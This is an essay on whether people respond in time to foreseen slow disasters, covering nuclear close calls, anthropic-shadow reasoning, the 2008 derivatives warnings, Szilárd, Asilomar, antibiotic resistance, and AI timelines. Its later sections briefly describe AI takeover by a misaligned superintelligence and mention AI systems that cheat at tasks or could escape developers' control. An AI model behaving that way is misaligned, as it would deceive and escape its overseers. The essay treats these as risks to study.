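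On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence reviewers in 1990 took the Soviet fear of attack seriously, but the historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that leaders in Moscow never expected one.

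In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute, listed 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. They found that individuals had repeatedly prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often in breach of orders or routine. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said much later that luck had prevented nuclear war. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagreed in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He examined 37 alleged close calls and concluded that prudent leaders and effective safeguards explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

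If each of the 13 incidents had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all of them was 25%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 88%. Survival wouldn't be very surprising even in the first case, so it can't settle this dispute. The evidence has to come from the details of the incidents, which give some support to both sides. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide on a launch, and they had their own reasons to doubt a warning of five missiles, which supports Tertrais. But Petrov was an engineer who distrusted a system he knew well, and he later doubted that the other officers would have done the same, so the safeguard depended partly on luck in who was on duty.

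People have also reduced the danger deliberately. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began the deep cuts. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* reports that both partly credited the scientists who had discovered nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that soot from burning cities could cause. This is a good example of a warning that changed policy before the disaster it described could happen.

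The treaties that came out of this effort have now lapsed. New START, the last of them, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, by the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026), mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, there was no dialogue at all, according to a source quoted in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ. Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

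In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). But on 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries, according to RT (*Рябков*, 2026). Nuclear war is therefore still undecided as a test of Adams' law, and one of the efforts to avert it has stopped.

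### The anthropic shadow

People will always find that humanity has never been destroyed, even if such disasters are common, because only survivors can look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this selection effect makes people underestimate the chance of catastrophes that could wipe out their observers. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of possible history that no one could look back on.

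Their argument uses a simple model. Let *P* be the chance that a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. They set *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

1. On 500 planets there is no eruption, and everyone survives.
2. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50 of them.
3. That leaves 550 planets with inhabitants, of which 50 have an eruption in their past.

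The survivors' records thus show an eruption on 1 planet in 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2. The records understate it by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everybody, people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

The same problem affects the physical record. Nobody could find a crater left within the last million years by an asteroid 100 kilometres wide, because the impact would have left nobody to find it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already warned that Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security" about events that destroy whole planets. They avoided this problem by using the ages of planets. If such events were frequent, most observers should find themselves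 on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that a planet suffers such a catastrophe less than once in a billion years.

Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural dangers, and their formula gives a much smaller correction for dangers that leave survivors. If nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, the historical record would understate the risk by only about 6%. Most imaginable nuclear wars would leave survivors, so this bias does little to explain why no such war appears in the record.

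### Why survival may still be evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He imagines Jack, who lives on a planet with the same kind of volcano and wants to estimate *P* from the geological record. Suppose, for example, that Jack finds two eruptions in 20 periods and knows that life had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

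The chance that life survived both eruptions is 10% of 10%, or 1%. It is 1% whether eruptions are common or rare, because it depends only on how many there were. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about *P* from life's survival. He should estimate *P* from two eruptions in 20 periods, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin that landed heads twice in 20 tosses.

Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 measures only one of two effects that cancel out. The records of surviving planets do contain fewer eruptions than expected from the true rate, but planets where eruptions are rare are also far more likely to survive. Suppose a planet has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, the planet has about 1 chance in 156,000 of lasting 20 periods. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, the planet has an 18% chance of lasting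 that long. Correcting for the missing eruptions but ignoring this difference in survival is base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

Thomas answers the objection that Jack could not have observed anything else by adding Jill, who lives on Mars, would exist whatever happened on Earth, and has studied Earth's record. Jill can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything relevant that she knows, and Thomas can't see how the only difference between them, that he is Jack and she is Jill, could bear on how often eruptions happen.

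Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. In his example, a player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. A reader doubted that the survivor learns anything, since a dead player couldn't have observed the other outcome. Crisford replied by asking whether the player should keep the same gun or switch for a second round. Players who keep it have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so anyone who would keep the gun is treating survival as evidence that it is the safer one.

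Thomas could defend the anthropic shadow only by adding two assumptions, that there are a very large number of inhabited planets and that observers must reason as if they were drawn at random from those living at the same point in their planet's history. The second is hard to defend, or even to define for aliens. Thomas acknowledges that his own argument also relies on a disputable claim about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. But the burden of proof now seems to lie with those who want to ignore our survival as evidence.

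Humanity's survival so far is better evidence about natural dangers than about human-made ones. Our species has existed for some 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping it out each year, the odds against lasting that long would be more than a million to one, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. The nuclear age is only about eighty years old. Surviving that long gives a 95% upper bound on extinction risk of about 3.7% a year, even without correcting for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe an extinction.

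### Warnings that keep failing

Survival can also discredit people who gave warnings. In October 2022, after Russian threats over Ukraine, President Joe Biden compared the nuclear danger with the Cuban missile crisis, as Fortune (2022) reported. No nuclear attack followed. The United States and its allies went on to send Ukraine rockets, longer-range missiles and fighter jets. As each delivery passed without escalation, some commentators concluded that the fear of escalation was groundless.

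The American writer Scott Alexander objected to this reasoning in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and then 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning meant only that the dose might be dangerous, so a safe outcome did not refute it.

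Alexander also puts numbers on the Ukrainian case. Suppose that under one theory each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, under the other it has none, and both theories seem equally likely. Three deliveries without an attack lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%. A commentator who had predicted an attack with 90% confidence each time would deserve to lose nearly all credibility. The loss of credibility should depend on how strong the prediction was, which people who say "they were wrong again" usually leave out.

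Alexander limits the argument to dangers that grow. A drug becomes more toxic as the dose rises, and an old man's chance of dying increases with age. Somebody who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy can't use this argument, because nothing makes that outcome more likely each time. When a danger isn't growing, Alexander would start from a fixed probability and stop trusting anyone who keeps confidently predicting the worst.

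Some of Alexander's readers thought he was too lenient with people whose warnings had failed. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that he had assumed the disputed point that a dangerous threshold lies ahead. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but that dose may be far above any that a patient would take. Similarly, something would surely make Putin use nuclear weapons, but it may be nothing that Ukraine's allies were considering. Each safe step makes it more likely that the threshold lies beyond the steps being considered, so each failed warning should reduce the warner's credibility somewhat.

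Another reader used an example to show how much survival should lower a belief in disaster. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a disaster will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. After one quiet day, their confidence should hardly change. After 990 quiet days, it should have dropped to about 50%, because the remaining ten days held only 1% of the original risk.

The example also supports Alexander's argument. On the first day, the chance of disaster within the next 24 hours was about 0.1%. On day 991 it is about 5%, because the remaining risk is concentrated in ten days. A listener can therefore be right to trust the forecaster much less than at the start, yet be more careful tomorrow than ever before. This holds only because the forecaster named a deadline. Without one, the listener can't tell whether a year without disaster has eliminated most of the risk or hardly any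 of it.

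## Historical studies made to predict the response to AI

A forecast of how people will respond to a new danger depends on the reference class, the past cases the forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from. Adams used every slow disaster that people saw coming. Some researchers who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, have looked for closer parallels. They found few and spent less than an hour on many of them.

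### How policy-makers handled similar problems

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled past problems resembling the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a past case informative:

1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
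2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

None of the six depends on how a case ended.

Sinick thought climate change was too different from AGI to be much use in predicting the response to it. Climate change mainly harms poor people in poor countries, and he expected it to do far less harm than an AGI disaster. A weak response to warming is therefore little evidence of how leaders would act if they believed their own lives were at stake. But MIRI points out that people who consider the risk from AI small may leave it for somebody else to deal with. If most policy-makers see AGI that way, the climate record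 becomes relevant again, because their response depends on how much danger they believe they are in.

He ruled out geomagnetic storms, in which eruptions on the Sun damage satellites and power grids, because the stakes were too small. Estimates of the average annual loss ranged from $30 million to $30 billion. Even the highest estimate adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

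Global coordination eradicated smallpox, which was still killing about two million people a year in 1966. The World Health Organization stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The virus infected only humans and gave nearly every patient an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. Eradication also benefited rich countries by ending the cost of routine vaccination, which was about $100 million in the United States in 1968. Sinick found the case only somewhat similar to AGI, since people had known the disease for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it. That history also makes smallpox a poor test of Adams' law.

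### The financial crisis of 2008

The best match Sinick found was the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the crisis began when house prices fell and borrowers stopped repaying risky mortgages. Banks around the world had bought securities based on these mortgages, often with borrowed money. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, increased the losses. Because banks negotiated many of these contracts privately, nobody could see how much each bank stood to lose.

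Brooksley Born had raised the problem of private derivatives ten years earlier, when she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that regulated some of the market. In early 1998 she planned to ask the public whether the rules needed changing. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, reportedly phoned her and said he had 13 bankers in his office who predicted that going ahead would lead to the worst financial crisis since the Second World War.

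Born published her questions on 7 May 1998 but proposed no new rules. The heads of the Treasury, the central bank and the stock market regulator objected the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether her agency had authority over this market. The Treasury then proposed a law to stop the agency from acting.

In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, given to a Senate committee in July, Born (1998) said that the main kinds of private derivatives were worth $28.7 trillion on paper, two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. About 3% of that was actually at stake. She also quoted Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, who had told Congress a week earlier that he had "no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom" in the next serious downturn. Greenspan, her most powerful opponent, saw the danger too, but he disagreed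 about the remedy because he trusted markets to regulate themselves. Born recalls in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* that he once told her he saw no need for a law against fraud.

Two months later, Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, nearly collapsed. It had started the year with about $25 of debt for every dollar of its own, and held far larger positions in derivatives. The central bank's New York branch feared that a sudden collapse would spread losses across the markets, so it persuaded 14 banks and brokers to put in $3.6 billion. In CFTC testimony (1998), Born said the episode "should serve as a wakeup call". In further CFTC testimony (1998), she pointed out that her questions in May had covered most of the problems it exposed, including excessive borrowing and a lack of transparency.

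Congress nevertheless froze the powers of Born's agency over these contracts that October. In 1999 a group of regulators reported on the hedge fund's near-collapse. At a U.S. House hearing, the committee's chairman said the report relied on the private sector to police itself "with only modest public help". Born left office that year, and in 2000 Congress exempted most private derivatives from regulation. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on derivatives tied to mortgages, and the government eventually committed about $180 billion to rescuing it.

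The inquiry concluded that the crisis was avoidable, and that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" but chose not to use it. The central bank, for example, could have set standards for mortgage lending. CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reports that four of the inquiry's members dissented. Three of them argued that housing bubbles and bank failures also occurred in countries with quite different rules, which makes it harder to put most of the blame on American regulators.

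Born warned about hidden debts and derivatives, which spread and enlarged the losses, but not about house prices, which started them. In 1998 most of the mortgages that later failed had not yet been made. Stricter rules on derivatives would probably have made the crisis smaller without preventing the housing bubble. The inquiry found that senior officials knew there might be a bubble, but didn't realise that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. In terms of Adams' law, the warning about derivatives was ignored, but few of the people in charge saw the whole disaster coming.

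Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. A recession hurts most businesses and many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent this one. He blamed overconfidence and the neglect of unlikely disasters. Some risks also went unaddressed because no agency considered them its job.

The inquiry's findings support him on these points, but the crisis doesn't fit his criteria closely. Financial crises happen fairly regularly, and preventing this one mainly required coordination within one country. Many bankers earned bonuses from the risks they took, and hardly anyone involved feared for their life. Governments also acted forcefully once the banks were failing, and probably prevented a second Great Depression. That is reassuring about AGI only if there would still be time to intervene after an AGI failure began.

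MIRI repeatedly warned that the work was preliminary and drew no confident conclusions from it. Sinick's account of the 2008 financial crisis relied on a single book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. He looked even more briefly at the ozone treaty and the Cuban missile crisis. He guessed that leaders in the missile crisis had taken an unacceptable risk even if the chance of nuclear war was only 1%.

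### Szilárd and Asilomar

While Sinick asked about governments, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, studied whether a few people can achieve anything by preparing early for a distant danger. Alexander Berger, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested several reasons to doubt that they could in the case of AI. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* uses these reasons to define a reference class of cases in which the danger is new, few leading scientists worry about it, and predicting it takes complicated reasoning. In these cases, people also start work on a remedy at least 15 years ahead, get little feedback on whether it is working, and would have little use for it if the prediction were wrong.

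Few successful efforts fit this description. That gives people working on AI safety reason to be pessimistic if it is because most such efforts fail, but much less reason if it is because hardly anyone has tried.

The best example Grace found was Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany when Hitler took power. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron makes an atom release two or more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. He patented the idea in 1934 and recognised that it might produce explosives. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936.

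According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study, it is unclear whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that he thinks Szilárd hoped for research money, and that other physicists had good reason to ignore Szilárd. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom that makes a bomb possible. Szilárd had a different reaction in mind, and planned to start his experiments with iridium, 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and in 1934 even a sensible listener would have struggled to tell whether this idea was a crank's or a visionary's.

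Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. In March 1939 Leo Szilárd and a colleague in New York confirmed that each split releases about two neutrons, enough for a chain reaction, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history. Szilárd asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany would not learn of it. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published his own neutron count, and several governments began weapons research as a result.

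MIRI concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, although it fell far behind for other reasons. One secret that may have helped was Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite works in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce.

Popular histories trace the American bomb to the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Wellerstein thinks the letter made little difference. It led to a committee that paid for modest experiments. The committee's chairman later failed to pass on a British report that a bomb was feasible. The programme sped up after a British visitor brought the report's conclusions to Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research.

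Szilárd's main aim was for the Allies to get the weapon first, so his work is an odd precedent for preventing a danger. But during the war he, Bush and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also foresaw a nuclear arms race. In September 1945 Bush urged President Truman to seek international control of atomic weapons, and warned that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". Negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bush's warning was ignored even though he had the president's attention and had just overseen the bomb's development.

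The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) also studied the development of the atomic bomb for its lessons about AI. He cautions that so much depended on chance that the same project might turn out differently a second time.

Grace's other case was the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, on combining the genes of different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that in 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. The next step was to put the result into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist worried about what would happen if they escaped. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked everyone to suspend certain experiments, and apparently everyone did. The conference replaced this pause with graded safety rules. American laboratories had to follow them to get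 government funding, and companies adopted them voluntarily.

The dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent, so Asilomar was a false alarm, though possibly a reasonable one. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Grace also asked whether the rules would have been enough if the danger had been real. If a new organism escaped about once a month and better procedures halved that rate, an organism that caused brief stomach aches would cause half as many, but one that could destroy civilisation in a single escape would still do so, about a month later.

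The case differs from AGI in important ways, because some of the most respected biologists of the time led the effort and the experiments they feared were about to happen, not 15 years off. The organisers also left military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes how people still hold up the meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves. But the scientists also wanted to avoid government regulation and get back to their experiments. Grace thought it unclear whether they would have given up a promising field over a moderate suspicion of danger.

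### A survey of twenty precedents

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts later searched more widely. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), he spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and rated how closely each resembled today's preparations for AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. He then combined the ratings using these weights:

| Criterion | What earns a high rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
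| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They could learn little from results along the way | 10 |
| Complexity | The solution depended on a complicated prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | Earlier solutions did not fit the threat | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
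| Specificity | The solution had few other uses | 2 |

The first two criteria make up more than two-thirds of the total weight. Szilárd, whom Korzekwa included for comparison, scored 7.24. Antibiotic resistance came next with 7.11, then Open Quantum Safe (6.80), a project to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break. The average was 5.6. Clair Patterson's work on leaded petrol scored only 3.74, because the lead was already doing harm. Korzekwa found no clear example of what he was looking for among the 20 candidates, but thought six deserved more research.

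The ranking is very uncertain. Korzekwa gave each case a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate, and the high estimate was on average 80% above the low one. By his high estimates, more than half of the cases would have scored above Szilárd's 7.24. The ranking also depends heavily on the formula for years in advance. Judging that people acted 20 years ahead instead of 10 adds 1.1 points to the total, about the gap between first place and ninth.

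The scores measure how closely an effort resembled work on AI, not whether it succeeded. Ehrlich's mistaken *Population Bomb* scored 5.99, slightly more than the Year 2000 repairs. The survey suggests close precedents are rare, but it doesn't show whether such efforts usually fail, which was Grace's question.

Its most interesting result is that people could nearly always learn something as they went along. The average rating on the feedback criterion was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who built mountain fortresses against an invasion that never came, could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

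AI Impacts gives two interpretations. Feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI will get it even if they don't expect to. Several of the historical cases also seemed to lack feedback at first. Or AI may be an exception, because the first system able to cause a catastrophe might have to be safe on the first attempt. The survey of past cases can't show which interpretation is right, because that depends on how AI systems behave. Developers can already learn from systems that cheat at their tasks, but people disagree about whether those lessons will still apply to a system that could escape developers' control.

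### Antibiotic resistance

The survey's highest-scoring new case began with a warning from Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, he said that once anyone could buy the drug in a shop, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself". Too small a dose kills the weakest bacteria and leaves the most resistant ones to multiply.

AI Impacts mistakenly puts Fleming's warning more than 20 years before the first documented resistance to penicillin. Doctors had found resistant bacteria in patients by 1942, and by 1948 more than half of the staphylococcal infections at one London hospital were resistant. If Korzekwa's rating assumed 20 years' notice, changing that to zero would lower the score by 3.1 points and move antibiotic resistance from second place to near the bottom. But Fleming gave his warning before most of the deaths, so resistance still qualifies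 as a slow-moving disaster that people saw coming.

Some governments responded by restricting sales of antibiotics, as Britain did in 1947, though in many countries people can still buy them without a prescription. Chemists also kept finding replacements. Methicillin, which killed staphylococci that penicillin no longer could, came into use around 1960, and British researchers reported resistance to it in 1961. The replacements kept doctors ahead of resistance for decades, but new kinds of antibiotic have become rare since the 1980s.

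One reason is that a good new antibiotic earns little money. Doctors sensibly save it for infections that nothing else can cure, so the company sells few doses. The American firm Achaogen got a new antibiotic approved in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. Overuse has a similar cause. A patient who takes an unnecessary course of antibiotics bears only a small part of the harm, and future patients bear the rest.

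A large international study in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that drug resistance killed 1.14 million people in 2021 who would probably have survived if the same infection had responded to drugs. Resistant infections were involved in 4.71 million deaths that year, including those 1.14 million. The narrower count was 1.06 million in 1990, when the population was much smaller, so each person's risk fell by more than a quarter between 1990 and 2021. But the study projects that the narrower count will rise to 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050 on current trends.

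Antibiotic resistance has therefore done serious harm, and its final outcome is still undecided. It also shows that quick feedback is not always enough to prompt sufficient action. A laboratory can find out within days whether a drug still kills a patient's bacteria, so doctors have known about the problem all along, but they and their governments lacked a strong enough reason to use fewer antibiotics and pay for new ones.

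### When shocks lead to treaties

Some people who work on AI policy hope for a warning shot, a limited accident or demonstration that makes a larger danger plain to decision-makers. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, compared four earlier shocks to find out when such shocks lead to international agreements.

It uses a theory by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who divided policy-making into three streams. In the first, people come to see something as a problem. In the second, experts work out solutions, often years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups. Big changes become possible when all three come together, usually for a short time, and somebody has to connect the solution to the problem before the opportunity passes. A disaster mainly affects the first stream,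 so it can frighten everyone without changing policy much.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before. The American government tightened its rules, and the industry set up an institute that inspected plants and compared their safety records. Other countries studied the accident and retrained their operators, but no treaty followed. The harm was confined to the United States, and Americans could fix the causes themselves.

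A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had agreed on two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made this speed possible. Both sides in the Cold War already belonged to it and trusted its experts. It could also build on the voluntary guidelines it had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The American institute set up in response to Three Mile Island eventually helped as the model for a worldwide association formed by nuclear plant operators.

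The Option Space draws five conditions from its cases. This table applies them:

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution already in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not yet proven | Disputed origin |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political interests aligned | No | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
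| Solutions ready | Mostly domestic ones | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two treaties in five months | Treaty in two years | Treaty adopted, not yet in force |

The ozone hole is a weaker example than The Option Space suggests, because the Montreal negotiators deliberately set the hole aside while its cause was unproven. A clear cause therefore helps but isn't always necessary.

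Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Chernobyl met all five, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. The condition about political interests is nearly circular unless someone measures those interests before the negotiations, since governments that sign a treaty evidently found it in their interest. The Option Space says that its conditions overlap and calls them a rough map, not a predictive model.

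The sinking of the *Titanic*, which The Option Space did not examine, tests the first condition. When the ship went down in April 1912, no international organisation for safety at sea existed. Britain invited other maritime countries to London, and in January 1914 they signed a convention that required enough lifeboats for everyone on board, radio watches and an ice patrol. So a shock can produce a treaty without an existing institution, at least when a leading country is willing to host the talks. However, the treaty took 21 months, compared with five after Chernobyl, and the First World War broke out before it could take effect. An institution seems to save time, which could be decisive for a fast-moving danger.

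A treaty can also leave much of the problem unaddressed. The two Chernobyl agreements covered what countries should do after an accident but set no safety standards for reactors. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

Near-disasters can fail to bring about regulation even within one country. Long-Term Capital Management's troubles had a clear cause, several regulators were already in place, and Born had asked the relevant questions four months earlier, but political support was missing. Oliver Guest, in a blog post for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives three reasons why leaders who fully understand a danger from AI might still do too little. They may not have time to take adequate measures, they may think the benefits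 justify the risk, or they may be unable to trust their rivals to keep an agreement. The second reason applies to Greenspan in 1998, who expected the losses and still thought the market was better off without Born's rules.

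## Whether AI is a slow and visible threat

When Adams applied his law to machines smarter than people, he assumed there would be plenty of notice. Whether he was right depends on how fast AI improves and whether people recognise the danger in time. Experts disagree about both. They also disagree about who gains from delay and whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards, which also affect how people respond.

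The main worry is that developers will build AI systems they can't control. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. If alignment fails in a superintelligence, the system might permanently take power from humanity, which is known as an AI takeover.

The warning dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". But people can foresee a danger for decades and still have only months to respond once it starts, as happened with Covid-19.

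### Speed

The case for a fast danger comes from the AI Futures Project, an American research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

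Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. They tried several methods:

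| What they extended into the future | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

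All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. But most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration as AI automates more research, so they could underestimate how fast AI will progress.

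The group's record is fairly good, though it has expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, when more data had come in.

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. In August 2025, Todd expected AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054,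 but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, missed by the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

These errors matter for Adams' law because they mean people have less time to respond than they expected. Schubert thought forecasters underestimate people's response to a danger, but here they underestimated how quickly the technology behind it would develop. A government that trusted the typical forecast in 2024 would have planned as if it had decades to prepare, which it may not have.

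The case for a slower danger is that powerful AI would take time to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They used "normal" to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, not to suggest that it is unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why they see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

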